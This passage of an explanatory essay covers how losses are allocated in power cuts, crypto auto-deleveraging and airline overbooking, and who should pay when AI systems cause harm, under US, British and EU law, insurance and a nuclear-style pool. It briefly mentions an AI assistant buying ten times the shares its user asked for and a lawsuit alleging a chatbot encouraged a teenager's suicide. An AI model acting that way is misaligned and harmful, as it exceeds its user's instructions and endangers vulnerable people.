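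Britain's grid operator tried a gentler version in the winter of 2022–23. It guaranteed customers at least £3 for each kilowatt-hour they avoided using in test periods, and about 1.6 million households and businesses saved roughly 3,300 megawatt-hours. Large users can earn far more. In August 2023, the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms received about $31.7 million in credits for cutting its power use in Texas, more than three times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month.

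These contracts fail when customers sign without expecting to be cut off. In California, large electricity customers had received discounts of around 15% for years with few interruptions. During the shortages of 2000–01, they were asked to cut their use repeatedly. Some kept using power and paid penalties. In January 2001 the state regulator suspended the penalties, which made customers' remaining commitments to cut use much less useful.

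Before the Texas winter storm of February 2021, some natural gas facilities had joined a programme that paid them to use less power in an emergency. Cutting their power during the storm reduced the supply of gas to power stations, which made the power shortage worse. A customer's asking price covers its own loss but not losses to people who depend on it, so a grid company has to exclude some customers who are willing to join.

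If the contracts don't free enough power, the grid company has to cut off people who never agreed. Researchers have recently looked for fair ways to do this. *Fairly Wired* (2025) uses a standard called *leximin*, which makes the worst-off as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Under leximin, a plan that gives two districts 10 and 14 hours of power is better than one that gives them 8 and 20, although the total falls from 28 hours to 24. This loss of efficiency, here 14%, is known as the *price of fairness*. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) reviews the price of fairness, differences in treatment between locations, and the measures of fairness used in network models.

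Fairness also matters after the power goes out, because some districts wait longer for repairs. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026) divides an area among repair centres and keeps adjusting the boundaries until the division meets its definition of fairness. Each centre needs information only from neighbouring centres. All such methods require someone to define hardship in advance. If hardship is defined as hours without power, for example, losing the use of a ventilator for an hour counts the same as losing the use of a television.

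### Closing the winners' positions

Cryptocurrency exchanges have a rule that lets them take traders' profits without asking. Many of their customers trade *perpetual futures*, bets on a coin's price that have no end date. With ten times *leverage*, a trader who deposits $1,000 can bet $10,000, so a 10% move against her wipes out her deposit. If the price moves further before the exchange can close her bet, she owes money she may never pay, and the traders on the winning side may not get all their profits.

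The exchange first tries to sell the losing position to willing buyers. In a severe crash there may be none, as Campbell, Hey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*. Exchanges also keep insurance funds for such shortfalls. If voluntary trading and reserves both fail, the exchange uses *auto-deleveraging* (ADL) as a last resort, forcibly closing the positions of traders who are winning.

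The exchange Hyperliquid publishes its formula. According to Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging*, the process starts when an account's value turns negative, and the software ranks traders on the other side by

$$\frac{\text{current price}}{\text{entry price}} \times \frac{\text{size of position}}{\text{account value}}.$$

Suppose a coin costs $120. Mia bought 100 coins at $100 and has $3,000 in her account, so her score is $1.2 \times 4 = 4.8$. Tom bought 100 coins at $60 and has $12,000, so his score is $2 \times 1 = 2$. The software closes Mia's position first, although Tom has made three times as much profit.

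The formula mixes two aims. Taking from people with large profits resembles charging those with the most money. Taking from people with high leverage removes the positions most likely to cause the next default, but those traders have the least collateral, relative to their positions, to absorb a loss. The formula also can't account for a trader's wealth or what she owns elsewhere. Someone who holds $100,000 of a coin may bet the same amount on its fall, so her gains and losses cancel out. If the exchange closes that bet and the coin drops another 20%, she loses $20,000.

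### How the losses fell in October 2025

On October 10, 2025, Donald Trump threatened China with a new 100% tariff. Bitcoin fell by more than $10,000 within minutes, and exchanges closed $19 billion of leveraged positions, as Molly White recounts in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*. Binance, the largest exchange, drew about $188 million from its insurance fund that day. Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging (ADL) across its main accounts for the first time in more than two years.

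Hyperliquid's records are public, so outsiders could study what happened. In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2025) counts 34,983 forced closures in 19,337 accounts. He estimates that insolvent traders left a shortfall of about $100 million, and that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more profit from winning traders than it needed to.

An earlier version of Chitra's analysis put the excess at about $650 million. In *Autodeleveraging, Hyperliquid, and the $653m Debate*, thogiti (2025) explains the main objection with a trader who has $1,500 of her own money in a $3,000 position. ADL can close the whole position while she loses only $750, but Chitra's model would count her full $1,500 as lost. He has since revised his method to count only lost profits.

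Hyperliquid's founder, Jeff Yan, argued that ADL had made users hundreds of millions of dollars by closing their bets on falling prices at favourable prices (Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*, covers the dispute). Campbell and colleagues cite a separate analysis that also found these closures profitable in hindsight, though results varied between traders. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Chitra measures losses at or just after the closure, while Yan's claim depends on later prices. A lucky rebound is also a poor defence of the rule, since prices might keep falling in the next crash.

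The exchange could have divided the closures differently. Suppose three traders have $1,000 each and positions of $10,000, $6,000 and $2,000, and the exchange must close $6,000 in total. A proportional rule cuts every position by a third. *Water-filling* cuts the most leveraged positions until their leverage is equal, so it closes $5,000 of the largest position, $1,000 of the next and none of the smallest. A queue like Hyperliquid's might close the whole $6,000 position and leave the others alone, if that trader's profit put her at the top.

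*Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) compared these approaches on the first large batch of closures in each of 18 Hyperliquid markets. Hyperliquid reduced 12,378 positions and closed 12,333 of them completely. The table shows how unequal the percentage cuts were (0 means everyone took the same cut), how many surviving positions would have run short of collateral within a day, and the extra losses at peak prices compared with water-filling.

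| Rule | Inequality of cuts | Positions short of collateral, by value | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperliquid's actual closures | 0.834 | 1.18% | $1.10 million |
| Water-filling | 0.735 | 0.54% | $0 |
| Rule between water-filling and proportional | 0.386 | 0.56% | $0.16 million |
| Proportional | 0 | 1.40% | $1.32 million |

Hyperliquid's closures were more unequal and riskier than those produced by water-filling or the intermediate rule. The replay assumes that traders did nothing after the first batch, so the dollar figures are rough. But it suggests that concentrating the loss on a few winners did little to make the exchange safer.

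### Whether accepting the terms counts as consent

Traders choose to use these exchanges, and the rules are public. BitMEX, which introduced the ranking by profit and leverage, shows traders their place in the queue. A trader who dislikes her place can reduce her position, and ADL doesn't affect anyone without an open position. A professional firm that knows the formula and trades there has really consented to the risk.

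This consent is weaker than that of the airline passenger, who knows what she will lose and what she will get, and can refuse. A trader can't refuse ADL when it happens, and nobody pays her a separate sum for accepting it. Hypercall, another exchange, states in its *Auto Deleveraging* documentation that traders can't opt out. The law firm Seward & Kissel notes in *Gone in 60 Seconds* that customers can sometimes negotiate terms with service providers, but at considerable cost, which is little help to someone trading $500. It is also hard to find an exchange with a different system, since Chitra estimates that more than 95% of trading in perpetual futures takes place on exchanges that use the BitMEX ranking.

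Even if every trader fully consented to the terms, an exchange would not learn who can best bear the loss, because traders all accept the same terms whether ADL would take away a small profit or their only protection against ruin. The exchange could learn more by paying traders a monthly fee to go to the front of the queue. But it would have to make sure that they kept positions open, since otherwise they could collect the fee while having nothing to close.

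None of the existing systems described here needs a learned model to choose who bears the loss. Airlines take volunteers and then follow written priorities, grid companies follow contracts, and Hyperliquid and BitMEX use fixed formulas. A learned model might still forecast how many passengers will turn up or how much power a city will need.

Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026), in *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, propose a rule that learns from each round of closures and adjusts how much profit it takes in the next. They estimate that their best alternative would have reduced the excess on October 10 to about $3 million. But traders, who can calculate their place under a fixed formula, would find it harder to predict a rule that changes during a crash.

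### A low price and a low burden

Simon's auction uses information that bank balances don't show. The mourner and the student might have equal savings, and only the mourner knows about the funeral. Simon (1994), in *The Airline Oversales Auction Plan*, observes that some passengers on any flight will wait for a small inducement, and an auction identifies them. The auction also largely answers the complaint from corrective justice, because the airline doesn't impose the delay on anyone who volunteers.

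But a low asking price can also mean that someone needs the money. If utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, and a delay lowers a person's wellbeing by $d$, the smallest payment $m$ that makes up for it is

$$m = W(e^{d} - 1),$$

where $W$ is her wealth. Suppose a delay costs a person with $20,000 0.02 units of wellbeing and a millionaire only 0.001. The poorer person would accept $404, while the millionaire would want about $1,000. The auction picks the poorer person, although the delay hurts her 20 times as much.

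If the airline pays her $500, the money raises her wellbeing by about 0.025 units and the loss lowers it by 0.02, so she still gains. The auction therefore selects someone who is better off taking the loss for money, but she may not be the person it hurts least. Paying every winner the lowest losing bid helps, because a poor passenger who would settle for very little gets the same as every other winner.

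The airline pays people to accept the loss instead of charging them to avoid it, and this difference matters a great deal. In the earlier example of a spinal injury, the person with $20,000 would pay at most about $19,900 to escape the injury but would want about $2.9 million to accept it. A grid company that buys interruptions has to keep poor families connected unless they agree to be cut off, but if it sold protection from blackouts, those families would be left without power.

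A bank could use the same approach for its fraud model by paying £2 a month to customers who agree to stricter checks. Suppose those checks bring a 5% chance each month that a legitimate payment is blocked. A customer who would lose £10 from a block expects to lose 50p a month, so she accepts. A tenant who would lose £200 expects to lose £10 a month, so she refuses, and the bank doesn't have to ask when her rent is due. Thieves might persuade their victims to leave the scheme just before a scam, so the bank would need to require a few days' notice.

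A self-driving car has no time to take bids from strangers before a crash, so its manufacturer would have to make any agreements in advance. Such agreements might work for property. For example, an insurer could offer a discount to owners who register their parked cars as ones to scrape first.

Such a market would go badly wrong for injuries. With the same figures, a person with $20,000 would accept a one-in-a-million risk of the spinal injury for 10 cents, while a millionaire would want $5. A company buying consent as cheaply as possible would sign up the poorer person, even though the injury would be just as bad for her.

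## Who pays after an AI system causes harm

A carmaker can't make a deal in advance with every pedestrian its cars might hit, so for most accidents the law has to determine afterwards who pays. When scholars argue that the party best able to absorb a loss should bear it, they are usually discussing this stage, because the payer loses only money.

### Logue's three conditions

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), the American insurance-law scholar Kyle Logue argues that both the manufacturers of AI systems and the businesses that use them should pay for every physical injury that arises from the systems' use, even if nobody was careless. His argument depends on three conditions.

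First, the company must be the cheapest cost avoider among the parties that liability can influence. Second, liability must not influence consumers' behavior. People misjudge risks, and their health and disability insurers charge them the same premium however dangerous the AI products they use. Third, the remaining risk must be insurable, which requires injuries to be mostly independent of each other.

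Two household robots illustrate the second condition. One costs $2,000, and the other costs $1,950 but has an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100,000 injury, an expected loss of $100. A buyer whose health insurer would pay the bill saves $50 by choosing the riskier robot, while other policyholders bear the expected $100 loss. If the manufacturer has to pay for injuries, the riskier robot's price rises by about $100, to $2,050, and the safer one becomes cheaper.

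Logue would move these claims out of the courts and into a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. Officials would decide claims and pay fixed amounts for lost money and for pain, and victims could no longer sue under state law for the same injuries.

He treats financial and legal AI differently. If an AI assistant buys 1,000 shares when its user asked for 100, the company should pay regardless of fault, because the assistant did not follow an instruction. If it recommends a sensible fund that then falls 30% with the rest of the market, the company should pay only if it was careless or disloyal. A market crash hits every customer at once, so no insurer can pool the losses.

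A bank's fraud model doesn't fit well into either group. Its errors are financial, but the bank can pool the losses because thefts from different customers are mostly independent. Car crashes cause physical injuries, but a faulty software update could make 100,000 cars dangerous on the same morning. It seems better to classify losses by whether they arrive together than by whether they are physical.

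### Paying twice for the same injury

Geistfeld warns that strict liability would raise the cost of insurance. His warning may influence judges because he is drafting the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, and courts often follow the institute's work.

Many victims already have health insurance. Under strict liability, the company's liability insurer covers the same injuries, and customers pay for that coverage through the price of the product, on top of their own health premiums. Geistfeld argues that strict liability is worthwhile only if the gain in safety exceeds this extra cost.

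Suppose each buyer of a product has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an injury that costs $100,000, of which her own insurance would cover $70,000. Suppose also that negligence is so hard to prove that nobody sues. Strict liability then cuts injuries by a fifth, which saves each buyer $2 a year on average. It also protects her against the uncovered $30,000. With $50,000 in wealth and logarithmic utility, she would pay about $1.27 a year above the expected loss for that protection, so her total benefit is $3.27 a year.

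The cost depends on how the money reaches victims. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), the American law professors Abraham and Rabin cite a 1986 study which found that victims received only 52% of the money spent on lawsuits over car accidents. At that rate, delivering $8 of compensation per buyer adds $7.38 in overhead. Buyers get the $8 back as compensation or, if health insurers reclaim what they paid, as lower premiums. They don't get the overhead back, so each buyer ends up about $4.11 a year worse off.

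Another study that Abraham and Rabin cite estimated that a true no-fault scheme for car accidents would spend only about 7% of its money on overhead. At that rate, overhead would be 60 cents per buyer, and each buyer would gain $2.67 a year. Geistfeld's objection is therefore much stronger against strict liability in court than against the scheme that Logue proposes.

The result also depends on how much harm injuries do beyond their financial cost. If each injury also caused $300,000 worth of uncompensated harm, preventing a fifth of injuries would save $8 per buyer instead of $2, and strict liability would be worthwhile even with expensive lawsuits.

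### Several companies behind one agent

Both arguments assume that the responsible company is easy to find. But an AI agent, which carries out tasks with little supervision, may involve one company that trained the model, another that built the agent and a third that runs it for a user. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) warns that if companies were liable only when at fault, each could point to the agent's autonomy to avoid liability. Under ordinary agency law, a principal is less likely to be liable the less control it has over its agent, so applying that law to AI would reward companies for leaving their agents unsupervised.

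Kolt would instead consider how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources each has to repair it. A court could look at who had the safety test results, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the money and technical staff to address the harm.

Suppose a user gives an agent $100,000 to run an online shop, and the agent sells faulty chargers that start a fire. The user never saw the agent's test results and couldn't change its design. If a large developer had those results and could have restricted what the agent sold, both parts of Kolt's test support making the developer pay.

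The test is less useful when its two parts conflict, as when a five-person startup designs a diagnostic model for a rich hospital chain. Kolt doesn't say how much weight each part should get. One solution is to let the patient claim full damages from the hospital, which could then recover what it can from the startup. The patient would be compensated, and the startup would still risk losing money.

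Kolt also points out a risk in demanding more care from specialised agents than from general ones. Rich companies might avoid making medical or legal agents and leave that work to smaller companies whose agents are less reliable.

### A fund for self-driving cars

Abraham and Rabin described in detail how a no-fault scheme for cars could work. It would start when a quarter of vehicles registered in the United States were highly automated, which is still a long way off. Anyone physically injured by the operation of such a car could then claim from a fund without proving that the car was defective. Manufacturers would pay into the fund according to their market share at first, and later according to how often and how badly their own cars hurt people.

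The fund would pay medical bills, apart from small deductibles, and up to $1 million in lost wages. It would also pay up to $500,000 for pain and lasting injury, and up to $1 million to the heirs of someone who died. Victims would give up most lawsuits against the manufacturer but could still seek punitive damages. Owners' insurance would cover property damage.

Abraham and Rabin considered making car owners buy insurance for themselves and their passengers instead. But owners don't control how a self-driving car drives. They could influence its safety only by comparing insurance quotes before buying, and the manufacturer would then have to work out from its sales figures that high premiums had put buyers off. Charging the manufacturer for injuries would influence safety much more directly.

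They add that the law then has no need to address the trolley problem, because the manufacturer pays for the consequences of whatever choices it programs. This settles who pays, but a company still has the incentive Casey identified to steer harm towards people who would cost less to compensate.

If injuries ended the careers of the two people in the earlier example, they would lose $600,000 and $3 million in wages. With the $1 million cap, the fund would pay 1.7 times as much for the richer person's lost wages as for the poorer person's, instead of five times. Payments for deaths would depend on the heirs' ages and their relationship to the victim rather than on income, which could make a person without close relatives the cheapest to kill. Abraham and Rabin would allow regulators to dictate the programming if manufacturers' choices proved unacceptable, and regulators would probably need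 to do so given these differences in payments.

### Britain pays the victim first

In Britain, the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* instead makes the self-driving car's insurer the first payer. If such a car injures a cyclist whose losses come to £200,000, the insurer is the first to pay that sum.

1. The cyclist has to show that the car caused the accident, at least partly, while driving itself. She doesn't have to find the flaw in its software.
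2. If she was a quarter to blame, the insurer pays her £150,000.
3. The insurer can then claim that money from anyone else who would have been liable to her, such as the manufacturer if the car was defective.
4. If the owner failed to install an update that he knew was critical to safety, the insurer still pays the cyclist but may reclaim the money from him, as far as the policy allows.

The insurer also pays a person who is injured while using the car under the policy. It owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident happened entirely because she carelessly let the car drive itself when it shouldn't have.

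This part of the Act has been in force in Great Britain since April 2021. Goudkamp describes the insurer's liability as strict. *The road ahead*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that the aim is to spare victims a long and expensive claim against the manufacturer. Parliament thus separated quick payment to victims from the incentive to prevent further accidents, which depends on the insurer's claim in step 3.

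If the car had no defect and nobody was careless, that claim fails. The insurer bears the loss and spreads it among car owners through their premiums. Keating might welcome this, since owners benefit from the cars. But it gives the manufacturer no direct financial reason to look for ways to prevent accidents that are currently unavoidable.

### The European Union looks for someone to sue

The European Union instead places liability first on the manufacturer. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the law on defective products and counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.

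Suppose a woman in France buys a household robot and it spills boiling water on her. To hold the manufacturer liable, she has to prove that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury. The court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence. It presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the robot obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court may also presume a defect once she shows that one was likely. The manufacturer can contest each of these presumptions.

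She can claim from the robot's manufacturer and, if the vision model made the robot defective, from the model's maker too. Because the robot comes from outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's representative in the EU. If there is neither, the company that stored and shipped the robot may be liable. If she can't identify any of these parties in the EU, a shop becomes liable if it fails to name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month. She can recover the full amount from any liable company, which can then try to recover a share from the others.

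This order gives her someone to sue close to home, which matters because the rules on compensation for cross-border AI harms are still underdeveloped (Tran, 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*). The order doesn't depend on who is richest, and ability to absorb a loss plays only a marginal role. For example, a manufacturer can agree in advance not to reclaim compensation from a small software supplier, and national governments can set up funds for victims when the liable company is insolvent.

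In its product liability directive, the European Union defends liability without fault as the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technology fairly. But victims can recover only if the product was defective, and the manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Some unavoidable losses therefore stay with victims. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a tenant whose bank blocked her rent payment.

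### The American dispute over developers

US courts are still working out how existing law applies to harm caused by AI systems. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that its chatbot encouraged him and that the company released the model despite objections from safety staff. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases about harm to teenagers. Courts used to dismiss most claims over algorithms early, but Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance* finds that they have begun to let such cases proceed.

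Legislators disagree about what should replace or supplement these lawsuits. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes three options: ordinary liability, immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose information, and a no-fault compensation scheme. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act takes the first approach and would let people sue developers under principles borrowed from product liability. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some state bills would make developers and the businesses that use their systems jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk management practices.

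California has passed a narrower law, AB 316, which stops a defendant from arguing that it isn't liable because the AI acted autonomously. As JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains, the law doesn't create strict liability. A company can still argue that it took reasonable care.

Opponents fear that special rules for AI would do more harm than good. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that they would deter people from using AI and favour rich companies over startups and charities. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that lawsuits could halt the growth of software, which has largely avoided them so far. The effect on startups is a problem for any rule based on ability to absorb losses, because if the law requires every developer to be able to pay enormous claims, only the largest can enter the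 market.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that one rule can suit every case. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on how the AI is used and the type of harm.

### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. One reason is that these models also benefit people who never pay the developer. A model that finds flaws in software can help criminals attack hospitals and help hospitals defend themselves. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the attacks but earns little from those the model prevents, so it may withhold a model that does more good than harm. A court applying negligence can take these benefits into account.

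Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law in two ways. American law rarely lets people recover purely financial or emotional losses from a careless stranger, so a customer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent might get nothing from the developer. He would let her sue if the same act by a human would be a crime or an intentional wrong. When a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to kill himself, he would also let a jury infer negligence from the malfunction alone. This would move the law closer to strict liability for the worst behaviour.

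The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that negligence law can't deal with dangerous behaviour that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. He cites a 1951 English case about a cricket ball, in which Lord Reid said that if cricket on a ground created a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". This is a good reply when the release was unreasonable. But if the release was reasonable, the victim bears the loss under negligence law, even if the developer could easily have paid.

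Ramakrishnan also applies Shavell's point that negligence can give better incentives than strict liability when an injurer couldn't pay for all the harm. In his example, a developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among several levels of safety. The last two columns show the expected costs.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total cost under strict liability | Society's total cost |
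|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses basic safety, which costs it $60 million in total. Under negligence, it chooses advanced safety if a court would accept that as reasonable care, because it then pays only $50 million.

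But society does best with comprehensive safety, and a negligence rule wouldn't produce it here. If the court required comprehensive safety, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid a cost of $60 million, so it would still choose basic safety and risk bankruptcy. Comprehensive safety would save the developer money only if it had about $30 billion to lose. The example gives less support to negligence rules than Ramakrishnan suggests, but it strongly supports his conclusion that regulators need to check precautions before anything goes wrong. He adds that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating dangers, because plaintiffs can use the findings against them.

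### Whether insurers can absorb the losses

Compulsory insurance could ensure that at least some money is available for compensation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares requiring businesses that use AI to carry insurance to requiring drivers to do so. The requirement would work only if insurers were willing to sell the cover, and many have become more cautious.

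In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, made optional clauses available that let an insurer exclude harm caused by generative AI, which produces text or images, from a business's general liability policy. Two shops that use the same chatbot may therefore have very different cover.

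Other insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced one, developed by the startup Armilla, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time in testing and later only 85%, the policy might pay. Such a policy does not cover the unavoidable errors of a model that works as intended, such as the 5% of wrong answers expected from this chatbot.

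Insurance cover is also small compared with the largest claims. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, and its developer can update it for all of them simultaneously. An insurer with customers in medicine, retail and law may think it has spread its risks even when those customers all depend on one AI supplier.

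Ordinary software has already caused a loss of this kind. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of it.

Shared flaws make insurance expensive even when they are rare. Suppose an insurer sells 500 policies that each pay up to $10 million, and each customer has a 1 in 200 chance of a full claim each year. The expected payout is $50,000 per policy. If the claims are independent, $120 million in reserve would be enough in almost any year. If one flaw would trigger all the claims at once, the insurer needs $5 billion. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, this would add $500,000 to the price of each policy, compared with $12,000 if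 the claims were independent.

The insurer could cap its total payout for a single flaw at $500 million. The policies would then be much cheaper, but in a disaster each customer would receive only a tenth of its claim.

Some widespread flaws cause losses gradually rather than all at once. If a bad update makes self-driving cars misjudge wet roads, the crashes will happen over hours or days, and the manufacturer can stop the fleet after the first few. Losses are much harder to limit when a flaw lets thieves empty thousands of accounts in a minute.

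### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s. American insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, and companies such as Westinghouse and General Electric were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which the government promised to pay up to another $500 million per accident.

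The industry has since taken over most of the government's share. Each site's operator must now carry $500 million in insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which makes roughly $15 billion available. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do.

Operators pay for the second layer only after an accident, so nobody has to keep $15 billion idle. Each operator also has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Insurers paid about $71 million for that accident, and no American accident has yet required the second layer.

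International nuclear conventions go further and name a single payer, the plant's operator, who is liable regardless of fault. Victims can't sue the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. The operator has to carry insurance, and some conventions also commit governments to contribute public money. This arrangement spares victims from having to work out who made the mistake, and insurers from covering the same accident under dozens of suppliers' policies.

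Governments may still end up paying far more than they planned. The operator of the Fukushima plant had ¥120 billion of cover before the 2011 disaster. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and the company could keep paying only with the Japanese government's support. A government can spread such a loss among all its taxpayers, but a company that expects a rescue has less reason to prevent a disaster. Charging companies in advance for this protection would reduce the public subsidy, though someone would have to estimate the risk.

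A similar pool for AI would cover only a small part of the $200 billion disaster in Ramakrishnan's example. If six leading developers each promised to pay $5 billion after an accident, the pool would provide $30 billion.

It is also unclear who the single payer should be. The nuclear rules hold the operator liable and protect the company that built the reactor. Applied directly to AI, they would hold the hospital that uses a diagnostic model liable and protect the developer, who is often better able to fix the model. In a 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Cristian Trout instead proposes that developers of the most advanced models be solely liable for catastrophes and be required to carry insurance.

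Making the developer solely liable would suit a model that runs only on the developer's computers. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy and alter it, and the developer can't recall it. Nuclear reactors are different because inspectors know where each one is. Sole liability would also relieve hospitals and banks of the cost of using a model carelessly, unless the developer could make them share the loss by contract.

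## Whether such rules help or hurt poorer people

A company that pays for an AI system's mistakes often recovers the money by raising prices. Poorer people pay those prices too, so a rule that makes a rich company cover the losses may still leave them worse off.

### Equal prices for unequal cover

Starting in the 1960s, American courts made manufacturers pay for many more injuries, partly to protect poor victims who had no insurance. The Yale law professor George Priest, in *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* (1987), argued that the change hurt the poor. Liability gives every buyer a kind of insurance with the product, and the product's price has to cover the average payout. High earners collect more when they are injured, because damages replace lost wages. Priest adds that medical bills and awards for pain also tend to rise with income.

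Suppose equal numbers of low and high earners buy a household robot. Over the robot's life, a low earner can expect $20 in damages and a high earner $100. The manufacturer raises the price by $60 for everyone. Each low earner pays $40 more than she can expect to get back, and each high earner pays $40 less, so low earners subsidise high earners. Priest compares this to charging all homeowners the same for fire insurance, whatever their houses are worth.

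Some low earners may stop buying the robot. A low earner who valued it at $30 more than its old price won't pay another $60 for cover worth about $20 to her. As low earners leave, the average payout to the remaining buyers rises, and the price rises again.

The result changes with the way the law sets payouts and the way the company sets prices:

| Arrangement | Low earner's average gain | High earner's average gain |
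|---|---|---|
| Same price, damages based on earnings | −$40 | +$40 |
| Same price, flat payouts averaging $60 a buyer | $0 | $0 |
| Price rises by $20 for low earners and $100 for high earners | $0 | $0 |
| High earners pay for everyone | +$20 | −$20 |
| Same price, damages based on earnings, legal costs take 48% | −$95 | −$15 |

Flat payouts end the subsidy but replace less of a high earner's wages. High earners might pay for everyone if a company offered a free version of an AI service and recovered its costs from subscribers. The last row uses the earlier estimate that victims receive 52% of the money spent on car accident lawsuits. The price would then have to rise by $115, and even high earners would lose money on average, though they would still gain some protection against a large loss.

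British fraud refunds raise the same problem. Suppose a poorer and a richer customer each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of falling for a scam, which would cost the poorer one £200 and the richer one £20,000. If the bank deducts £100 from each claim, their expected annual refunds are 10p and £19.90. If the bank recovered the cost through equal fees, it would charge each customer £10 a year. If it paid slightly less interest on savings instead, the richer customer would probably pay most of the cost.

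Payouts to people who didn't buy the product can reverse Priest's result. If only high earners own robots, and the robots sometimes injure low-earning neighbours, money flows from richer buyers to poorer victims. Such payments were a small part of product liability when Priest was writing. *The First-Party Insurance Externality* (Hanson and Logue, 1990) cites a study of large claims closed in 1985, in which bystanders received less than 14% of the money. Cars injure many more bystanders than most household products do.

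### Replies to Priest

Priest thought people should rely on their own health and disability insurance for accidents that nobody could sensibly prevent. Hanson and Logue reply that this insurance contains subsidies too. Most Americans with private health insurance got it through an employer, and everyone in a large group usually paid the same premium whatever their risk. Their reply is stronger for medical bills than for lost wages, because disability insurance usually costs more for people with higher pay.

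They also doubt that rich and poor people buy the same products. Golfers tend to earn more than bowlers, so a bowling ball maker can add less to its price than a golf ball maker can. If 80% of the buyers of a basic robot were low earners, its price would rise by $36 instead of $60, and each low earner would lose $16 instead of $40. But this helps low earners less with a product that nearly everyone uses, such as a bank account.

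Dividing the market like this can also leave poorer people with more dangerous products. In *Product liability in markets for vertically differentiated products*, Baumann, Friehe and Rasch (2015) model two competing firms that must pay for injuries. One sells a less safe product cheaply to consumers who would suffer little harm, and the other sells a safer product at a higher price to those who would suffer more. If the law measures harm largely by lost wages, low earners fall into the first group and are sold the less safe product. They avoid subsidising high earners but face a greater risk of serious injuries, such as a broken spine.

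Steven Croley and Jon Hanson later defended enterprise liability more broadly. *Rescuing the Revolution* (Croley and Hanson, 1993) argued that its early supporters had good instincts but weak economic arguments, and that failures in consumer markets justified the rule. Croley and Hanson also questioned the common view that injured people receive more compensation than they would choose to buy as insurance. Priest had estimated tort payments at 2.6 times the cover consumers would buy voluntarily, partly because few people insure against pain. But *The Nonpecuniary Costs of Accidents* (Croley and Hanson, 1995) argued that sensible people might well want such insurance, and that market obstacles could explain why they don't buy it.

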